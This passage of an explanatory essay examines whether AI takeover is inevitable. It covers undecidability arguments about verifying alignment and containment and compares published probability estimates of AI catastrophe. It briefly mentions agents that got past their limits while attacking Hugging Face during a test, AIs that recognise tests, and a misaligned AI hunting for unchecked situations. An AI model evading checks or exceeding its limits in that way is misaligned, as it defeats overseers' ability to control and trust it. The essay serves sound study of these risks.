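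Most people also care less about a second million dollars than about the first, whereas a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value the last one as much as the first. Suppose that taking over the world would give an AI a million times the resources it has now. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, that gain could outweigh almost any concern it has for people. If each tenfold increase is worth only one more point to it, the whole gain is worth six points, and a modest concern for people could outweigh it. Intelligence itself doesn't make an AI value resources in direct proportion, but nothing guarantees that an AI will value each addition less as it gets more.

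## Arguments from mathematical impossibility

Predicting whether an AI would seize power takes some knowledge of its goals, and some researchers think nobody could ever know enough. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can predict what every computer program will do, and an AI is a computer program. Some people conclude that nobody can prove an AI to be aligned, and a few also conclude that misalignment is certain. Unlike Landry's proof about self-maintaining machinery, these proofs about programs are short and experts accept them, but people disagree about what follows from them.

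### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten will finish, but one that keeps adding 1 will run forever. The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists.

Suppose somebody has written a program, Predictor, that always answers this question correctly. We could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does two things:

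1. It runs Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

Now suppose Contrary is given its own text. If Predictor's answer is that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is that Contrary will run forever, it stops. Predictor is wrong either way, so no program can do what Predictor was supposed to do.

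People can still tell whether many particular programs stop, as with the countdown, but other cases are extremely hard. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is harmless only if no such number exists. Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that none does, but the problem was still open in November 2026, when Pérez-Acle wrote. He ran the program on every even number up to 2,000,004 and it found nothing. That doesn't establish what the program will do later, though a proof of the conjecture would.

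In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from whether a program stops to almost anything else it might do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) explains that Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, not to how it is written. Anyone can count a program's lines, but no general method can tell whether a program will ever output the number 7. Alignment concerns what an AI does, so the theorem applies to it.

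### A perfect harm detector

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, used the halting problem to argue that perfect containment is impossible. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that a program, Harm, can take any other program and its input, and always answer correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I. We want to know whether T will stop.
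3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and only if T stops.
5. So we could use Harm on HaltHarm to find out whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Their definition of containment is very demanding because it requires a controller to block every harmful program and let every harmless one run. Without the second requirement, the task is easy, because the controller can block everything. Such a controller would be useless, but a much less strict one can still let no harmful program through.

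Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could harm people. A laptop connected to a dangerous machine meets both conditions. Nobody can predict the effects of every program someone might load onto it, but harm isn't certain, because people can choose what to load. Even Yampolskiy, who is nearly certain of doom, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

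Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem doesn't apply to them, but they still have far too many possible states to check. A memory of a million bits, tiny by modern standards, can be in 2^1,000,000 different states. A time limit doesn't help much either. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs will do within a time limit must, for some programs, take about as long as the limit itself, so it can do little better than run them.

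### What the newer results cover

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method of checking AIs can be safe (never passing a misaligned system), fair (never failing an aligned one) and fast all at once, though it can have any two of these properties.

| Virtues kept | Virtue lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and fair | Fast | Exact solvers, which can take exponentially long |
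| Safe and fast | Fair | Cautious methods that guarantee behaviour only on some inputs |
| Fair and fast | Safe | Scores on ordinary tests |

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect method for checking AIs that can carry out any computation with unlimited memory, however long the method takes. Agarwal says that today's language models don't strictly belong in this group, because they handle a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision. Checking ordinary neural networks is "NP-hard". If P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved, no method can solve such a problem quickly in every case. Some methods are still quick in many cases, and chip designers routinely solve large problems of this kind.

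Agarwal separately argues that testing can't always tell an aligned system from a misaligned one. Suppose a system has a single setting, a threshold, and outputs 1 for any input above it and 0 for the rest. We call the system aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries no input in that gap can't tell them apart. However many inputs the tester tries, some gap will remain. This is a real limit on testing, but it doesn't apply to someone who can look inside the system and read the threshold. Nobody knows how to read a large network's goals that way, but no theorem rules it out.

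Agarwal also trained a tiny network, with 32 units in its middle layer, to keep its output above a safe level throughout a square region. A fast, conservative method could guarantee this for at most 49% of the region. That is discouraging for such a small network, though a slower, exact method could probably have settled the question for the whole region.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A single dangerous response is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm, in every case, that there are none. Yao says the result still holds if we tolerate some errors, provided the tolerance is smaller than the smallest possible error rate above zero. But a tolerance that small allows no errors, so the result applies only to checking for perfect safety.

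Yao also presents a paradox. We use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for good behaviour. To teach an AI those rules, we would need examples covering all of them, but we would need the list to produce those examples. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The same reasoning applies to handwriting recognition. Nobody can list every rule for what counts as a handwritten 7, yet networks learned to read digits with more than 99% accuracy. They still make occasional mistakes, so the paradox may show that a learned system won't be perfect, but an imperfect system won't necessarily take over the world.

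Another of Yao's theorems is that safe settings take up zero volume among all the possible settings of a network, so training will almost never find one. This has the usual weakness of counting arguments, which is that training doesn't pick settings at random. Yao's own evidence doesn't fit the theorem well either. Of 50,000 simple policies that Yao chose at random, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold, when none should have if safe policies had zero volume.

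Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim of inevitability in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They say that misalignment is inevitable because full alignment is mathematically impossible. In their proof, they imagine an AI agent that runs some program in the background. The agent's answers keep changing while the program runs and settle down if the program stops. A method that could tell whether any given agent's answers will settle down would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. They infer that nobody can control or steer AI behaviour.

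The proof is sound as a claim about whether an agent's answers settle down, but settling down isn't the same as alignment. An agent could repeat the same terrible advice forever, or never settle down because it keeps finding new ways to help. The existence of some unpredictable agents also doesn't make every agent impossible to steer. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found in their own experiments that the safeguards on commercial models were fairly effective at keeping the models from changing their opinions under provocation.

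They don't predict a takeover, either. They think AI is unlikely to develop an ambition to take over because it lacks the drives that evolution gave people, and they expect the worst harm to come from people who misuse it. They propose keeping many different AIs in competition so that none dominates.

### Software that people have proved correct

Rice's theorem applies to all software. If a program had to fail in a certain way just because no general method can check all programs for that failure, every program would eventually fail in every way that some program can. Two well-known programs show that this is false.

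CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote it together with a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs, many of them in compilers in everyday use. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations by the parts that the proof covered, though they found a few errors in other parts.

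The other program, seL4, is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what all other software can reach. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years.

Neither project contradicts Rice's theorem, because neither team needed a method that worked on every program. Each team had one program to verify and designed it to make the proof possible. The seL4 team, for example, avoided some common features of its programming language that would have made the proof harder.

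In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that developers could, and should, build a provably aligned AI out of parts with proven properties. In their simplest design, a second program judges each output and replaces any bad one with something harmless. This works if the AI always finishes its answer and somebody can write a reliable judge. They admit that writing the judge is the main difficulty. An AI agent that works in a loop, taking one action after another, may never finish, so they would limit the number of steps.

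A checker can also reject some safe programs. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, lets users add small programs to its kernel only if an automatic checker can establish that they are safe. Until 2019 the checker rejected every program that contained a loop, although many loops are harmless. People put up with this because the checker was still useful. Pérez-Acle cites it as an example of working within the theorems' limits, though bugs in the checker have let dangerous programs through.

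### Why undecidability can't show that every AI is misaligned

The theorems are incompatible with the claim that all AIs are misaligned. If every AI were misaligned, a detector that always answered "misaligned" would always be right, and the theorems rule out such a detector. Rice's theorem applies only when some programs have a property and others lack it. Agarwal's proof therefore needs an example of an aligned system, and the example it uses is a program that outputs 1 for every input.

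A pessimist can fairly reply that such a program is useless and that every powerful AI might still be misaligned. But undecidability doesn't support the claim that they all are, even if we consider only powerful AIs. If no general method can tell which of them are aligned, then some of them are aligned, because otherwise a detector that always answered "misaligned" would work. If a general method does exist, the impossibility argument no longer applies.

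It doesn't show that any particular AI is misaligned either. To reach that conclusion, the argument has to move through three claims:

1. No method can give the right answer about every system.
2. Nobody can prove that this system is aligned.
3. This system is misaligned.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, as CompCert and seL4 illustrate. The third doesn't follow from the second, because a system can be aligned even if nobody can prove it, just as the program that searches the even numbers may be harmless. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* itself says that some AIs would be safe even though a given system of logic could not prove it.

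The theorems also contain no dates or probabilities, so someone arguing that small risks will add up to a takeover still needs to estimate those risks in some other way.

### Systems that nobody designed for proof

A pessimist can accept all of this and still object that CompCert and seL4 are poor comparisons for modern AI. Their developers wrote every line with a proof in mind. A frontier model consists of at least billions of numbers, which training has adjusted to get good results, not to make the model easy to check. The developers of CompCert and seL4 could also write down exactly what their programs should do. Großmann argues that nobody can do this for alignment, because people's values conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself.

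Learned systems may be especially hard to check by testing. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) studied how many examples it takes to be sure that a system has learned exactly the right rule. Some systems need few, but adding a single unnecessary component to a simple circuit can make the number grow exponentially with the size of the input, and large networks have a lot of spare capacity. Accepting a small error rate instead can leave an enormous number of failures. If each input is a string of 100 ones and zeros, a system with an error rate of one in a billion fails on more than a billion trillion inputs.

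*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system can recognise a test, more data from the same kind of test may never be enough to tell an aligned model from a misaligned one.

Two of Pérez-Acle's experiments suggest when the theoretical limits matter in practice. In one, he generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% did something forbidden. Watching each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every such program he could identify. In the other, he wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. Like Contrary, each program ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. These programs fooled every checker every time, except one that simulated them for the full time allowed, which was slower than the others and was never fooled.

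Yao argues that a highly capable AI would be more like the second group. If its goals conflicted with ours, it would search for the rare situations that its developers had failed to check, so its good average behaviour would offer little reassurance. This is a strong reason to take worst cases seriously, but it assumes the AI is already misaligned, so it can't show that misalignment is certain. A milder form of the problem can arise without a hostile goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to finish a test when they found a way past their limits.

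Even a proof protects people only against the threats its authors included. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves as its makers describe, and it did not cover timing. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that lets one program learn another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. A superintelligence might find many such gaps, including some in the behaviour of the people who supervise it.

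Developers could avoid part of the problem by proving things about the AI's surroundings instead of the AI itself. A verified kernel could limit which files and machines a model can reach. Developers could also require the AI to attach a proof of safety to each program it writes. A small, simple checker could then test the proof without relying on the AI, and reject any program that lacked a valid one. Neither measure would stop an AI from persuading a person to do something harmful. Filters on what people ask and what the AI answers could help, but Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues, who constructed models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from innocent ones.

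Großmann also discusses the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which would combine a model of the world, a definition of safety and a program that checks one against the other. Its guarantees would be only as good as its model of the world, and an accurate model of a whole society would be hard to build. Großmann accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but considers them the right standard for a general guarantee, which has to hold in rare cases too.

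People already rely on a lot of software that nobody has proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet for practical purposes we are confident that it won't. They doubt that we can be as confident about a superintelligence. That seems right, since our confidence in phone apps comes from long experience and knowing that an ordinary app can do very little.

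A weaker conclusion is still justified. No general method can certify every AI, and nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is aligned. So anyone who used anything like present methods to build a system powerful enough to take over would be accepting a risk that nobody could show to be zero. This is a good reason to reject a developer's promise of complete safety and to limit what unproven systems can do. But we can't use the theorems to work out whether the risk is one in two or one in a million.

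## From argument to probability

None of the arguments so far shows that takeover is certain, but people who fund research, write laws or choose careers still have to judge how likely it is. They need at least a rough probability, and to know how much it depends on each assumption.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Any probability derived from an argument assumes that the argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out how much this matters for safety reports. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that its authors overlooked something is far higher, so most of the real danger comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

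If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

where the symbol | means "given". People tend to forget the last term. It is the chance of X on whatever other evidence we have after discarding the argument, and it is rarely zero, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues were mainly worried about estimates that are too low, but they note that the formula also pulls down extremely high ones. Suppose an argument puts the chance of AI takeover at 95%, you are 70% confident that the argument is sound, and you would put the chance at 10% without it. Your estimate should be

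0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

or about 70%. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Confidence in the argument falls to 50% | 52.5% |
| Confidence in the argument rises to 90% | 86.5% |
| The argument gives 99.99% instead of 95% | 73.0% |
| The chance without the argument is 1% | 66.8% |
| The chance without the argument is 50% | 81.5% |

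Raising the argument's own figure from, say, 99% to 99.9% makes little difference, because the argument itself may still be wrong. Looking for its weakest step is more useful. The five tests can help with that, though they don't produce a percentage.

Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves almost no room for a mistake in his argument, and mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other papers contain mistakes but are never retracted. Experts also make serious errors when lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

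A second argument for the same conclusion helps only if it could still be right when the first is wrong. Suppose the second argument, if sound, would make takeover 80% likely. If it has a 50% chance of being sound when the first argument fails, the overall estimate rises from 70% to 80%. If it has only a 10% chance, because the two share a doubtful step, the estimate rises to 72%. Most arguments for takeover share at least the assumption that somebody will build a superintelligence.

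### Multiplying the steps

We can also break an argument into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* with six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
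| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

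Carlsmith called the result unstable. It ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. His probability for the first premise now looks too low. Raising it to 95% and leaving the others unchanged would give a result of 7.5%.

His reviewers disagreed much more widely. Soares estimated more than 77%, while Thorstad, the critic of power-seeking arguments, estimated 0.00002%, mostly because he gave the third premise a 0.1% chance and the fifth 0.5%. Ord's formula is a useful check on the low figure. If there is a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is at least 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his estimate.

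Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who multiply the probabilities of steps like this usually get an answer far too low. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's method gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

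Yudkowsky blames three habits. When people estimate the later steps, they don't adjust enough for the earlier ones having happened. They forget that an outcome may not need every step on the list. And they avoid extreme percentages, so a longer list produces a smaller answer. Silver's forecast shows the first habit. A candidate who has surprised everyone four times is probably stronger than they thought, and Silver's later percentages did not allow for that. Trump's win alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

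It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, and make disaster look almost certain by listing many routes to it and giving each a modest chance.

| Number of parts | Disaster needs every step, each 80% likely | Disaster needs any one route, each 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 12 | 7% | 93% |

The last column assumes that the routes are independent, which the routes to AI takeover are not.

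In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects that Carlsmith's answer depends on whether catastrophe or survival has to satisfy all the conditions. He reverses the exercise by supposing that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. If these conditions have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Soares says these are not his own numbers, and that he chose them to show that moderate doubt about each step can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely.

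Soares's own view is gloomier. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90% because so many things have to go right. He admits that they are correlated, mainly because they depend on how competent humanity is, and this makes a large difference. Suppose ten things must go right, and each has a 95% chance if humanity is competent and a 60% chance if it isn't. If the chance of competence is 30%, each has about a 70% chance overall. Treating them as independent would put the chance that all ten go right at 3%, but the correct answer is 18%. Soares accepts this reasoning but thinks competence is unlikely, citing the response to COVID-19. A reader of his essay noticed that he never lists as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

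Carlsmith answered Soares that some predictions do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities of the steps. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides and to make any common cause a separate premise. That seems right, and one of Yudkowsky's readers who had competed in a forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters multiplied probabilities this way all the time.

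After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog split the route to catastrophe into five stages and estimated its probability at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected that the blogger had treated the failure of earlier safeguards as weak evidence about later ones at several stages. He parodied the method by splitting the next century into years. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year, it has a 63% chance of dying within the century. Bentham's Bulldog had already said that he was allowing for the earlier failures, but the numbers alone don't show whether he allowed enough.

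A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by doing the calculation twice, once from what disaster requires and once from what survival requires. If the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, at least one estimate is wrong. Restating the first calculation doesn't count as a second one. Carlsmith also gave a version in which humanity escapes if any premise fails, and it came to 95%, but as Soares pointed out, this is the same calculation in different words. It also helps to estimate each later step as if the earlier ones had already happened, and to add some probability for routes to disaster that are not on the list, as Carlsmith did by adding a percentage point or two.

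Even a list of safeguards can mislead in this way. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc discusses an analysis by Cappelen and colleagues in which humanity has four ways to survive: AI stops improving for technical reasons, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably catch and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of that is about 6% if each has an independent 50% chance of working, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues were too quick to doubt that AI's goals could turn out to be harmless. They expect AIs to come into conflict with some people, but countries do too, and such conflict alone is no reason to expect AIs to destroy humanity.

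### Scoring an argument for 2100

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published an unusually clear argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The conclusion follows if all five of its premises are true, and Dung invites readers to assign their own probabilities to them. The table gives three illustrative sets of probabilities.

| Premise | Optimist | Middle | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
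| By 2100 people can build AI capable of disempowering humanity | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| If they can, they will | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| If they do, they will also build a misaligned AI that is capable of it | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| If they build one, such an AI will try | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| If it tries, it will succeed by 2100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 2.4% | 20% | 75% |

The last premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This makes the first premise more demanding than it looks. The AI has to be able to beat everyone who resists, including people with powerful AI systems of their own. Progress since 2024 makes it much easier to believe that a very powerful AI is possible, but it is weaker evidence that no other AI would be as powerful.

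Competition supports the second premise, but very few organisations can build frontier systems today, and two governments could stop most of the work. Dung defends the third premise partly by pointing out that many developers might build powerful AI, so one careful company is not enough. This is a good reason to assign a high probability only if the technology spreads. The fourth premise is the most doubtful because, although power is useful for many goals, an AI can have a goal nobody intended without wanting to rule the world. But the premise becomes more likely if people build thousands of misaligned systems, since only one of them has to try to take over.

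The scores are also correlated. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will give high scores to both the third and fourth premises. If you think the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, your estimate should be the average of 2.4% and 75%, or 39%. Averaging their scores for each premise and then multiplying would give only 21%. This is a small example of the problem Yudkowsky complains about, and it affects anyone who fills in such a table with moderate numbers.

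Each total is a lower bound, because people could lose control in ways the premises leave out. For example, institutions might gradually stop serving people even if no AI tried to seize power. But multiplying the total by your confidence in the argument would count the same doubts twice. Dung's logic is valid, so any doubts about the argument are doubts about its premises, which the scores already include.

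### What forecasters and researchers estimate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was the most careful attempt to collect such estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that the tournament recruited 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" who had done well in earlier short-term forecasting contests. Participants made their own forecasts, debated with others of the same type, and then debated in mixed groups, with chances to revise. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

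Josh Rosenberg and colleagues then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. They had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. So the two sides probably didn't disagree mainly because they were unaware of each other's arguments. They disagreed much less about the chance of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which suggests that they differed partly about how soon such outcomes would happen.

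Results from the tournament's short-term questions have since given some evidence about who was right on that point. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. This is a reason to raise their estimates for anything that depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, but it isn't evidence about what such an AI would do.

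*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one of the largest of its kind. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Other respondents estimated the chance of such an outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. This narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording clearly affected the answers.

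The answers also depend on who is asked. When researchers adapted the question for the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer before the event was around 50%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. They may be less worried because they haven't heard the arguments, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. Carlsmith acknowledges that most of the people he discusses the subject with share his concern, and that this probably affects his judgement.

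*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the survey's question and got answers similar to people's. The models learned from human writing, including writing about this risk, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

Several researchers gave much higher figures in 2026. In September, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two other figures, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

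| Who | When | Outcome | Horizon and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, median | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
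| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | 2026 | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

We can't rank these figures by size alone, because they cover different periods. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance within ten years would become about 54% by 2100, while a 3% chance between 2022 and 2100 would be only 0.4% in any ten years. On that assumption, Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk at least 27 times that of the tournament's experts, although his headline figure is only a little over three times theirs. But if nearly all the risk comes during the first years of superintelligence, the risk within ten years could be almost the same as the risk by 2100.

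Some of these estimates can still be compared. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years implies at least a 10% chance by 2100, so Hubinger does disagree with the superforecasters. Irving gave no time horizon, so his figure may or may not conflict with theirs. Williams's figure applies only if nobody regulates or slows AI development, so to compare it with the others we would need to know how likely he thinks that is. Grey and Segerie, who list personal estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%, add that people mean different things by "doom".

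### Acting on a number

People can act without settling these disagreements or believing that disaster is certain. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. Like people who warn about AI, they had no large statistical trials to rely on. Managers went ahead with the launch, and seven astronauts died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the case to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. One objection is that a big enough imagined disaster, however improbable, could then justify almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the chances people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

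*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one of the strongest possible responses, a worldwide halt, though much of the expert opinion it cites is well short of certainty. In the 2023 survey, for example, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If a halt cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 4%, it would save almost 500 million lives on average, out of about eight billion people. We would have to weigh that against the cost of enforcing the halt and the deaths of people waiting for cures that AI might have found. Both could be very large, but a 10% risk is plainly enough to make the comparison worth doing.

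The case for such a decision depends on how far an action would lower the risk. Someone who believes that disaster will happen whatever anyone does has to put that reduction at zero, and so has less reason to act than someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks people could halve it. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky as calling survival "unattainable" in a 2022 post, which encourages readers to give up if they take it literally. Yudkowsky himself has not given up, and now campaigns for a halt, which makes sense only if a halt could work.

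The same certainty can also lead companies to race, as Fisher and Severini warned. A leader who thought an agreement had even a one in three chance of holding would have something to lose by racing.
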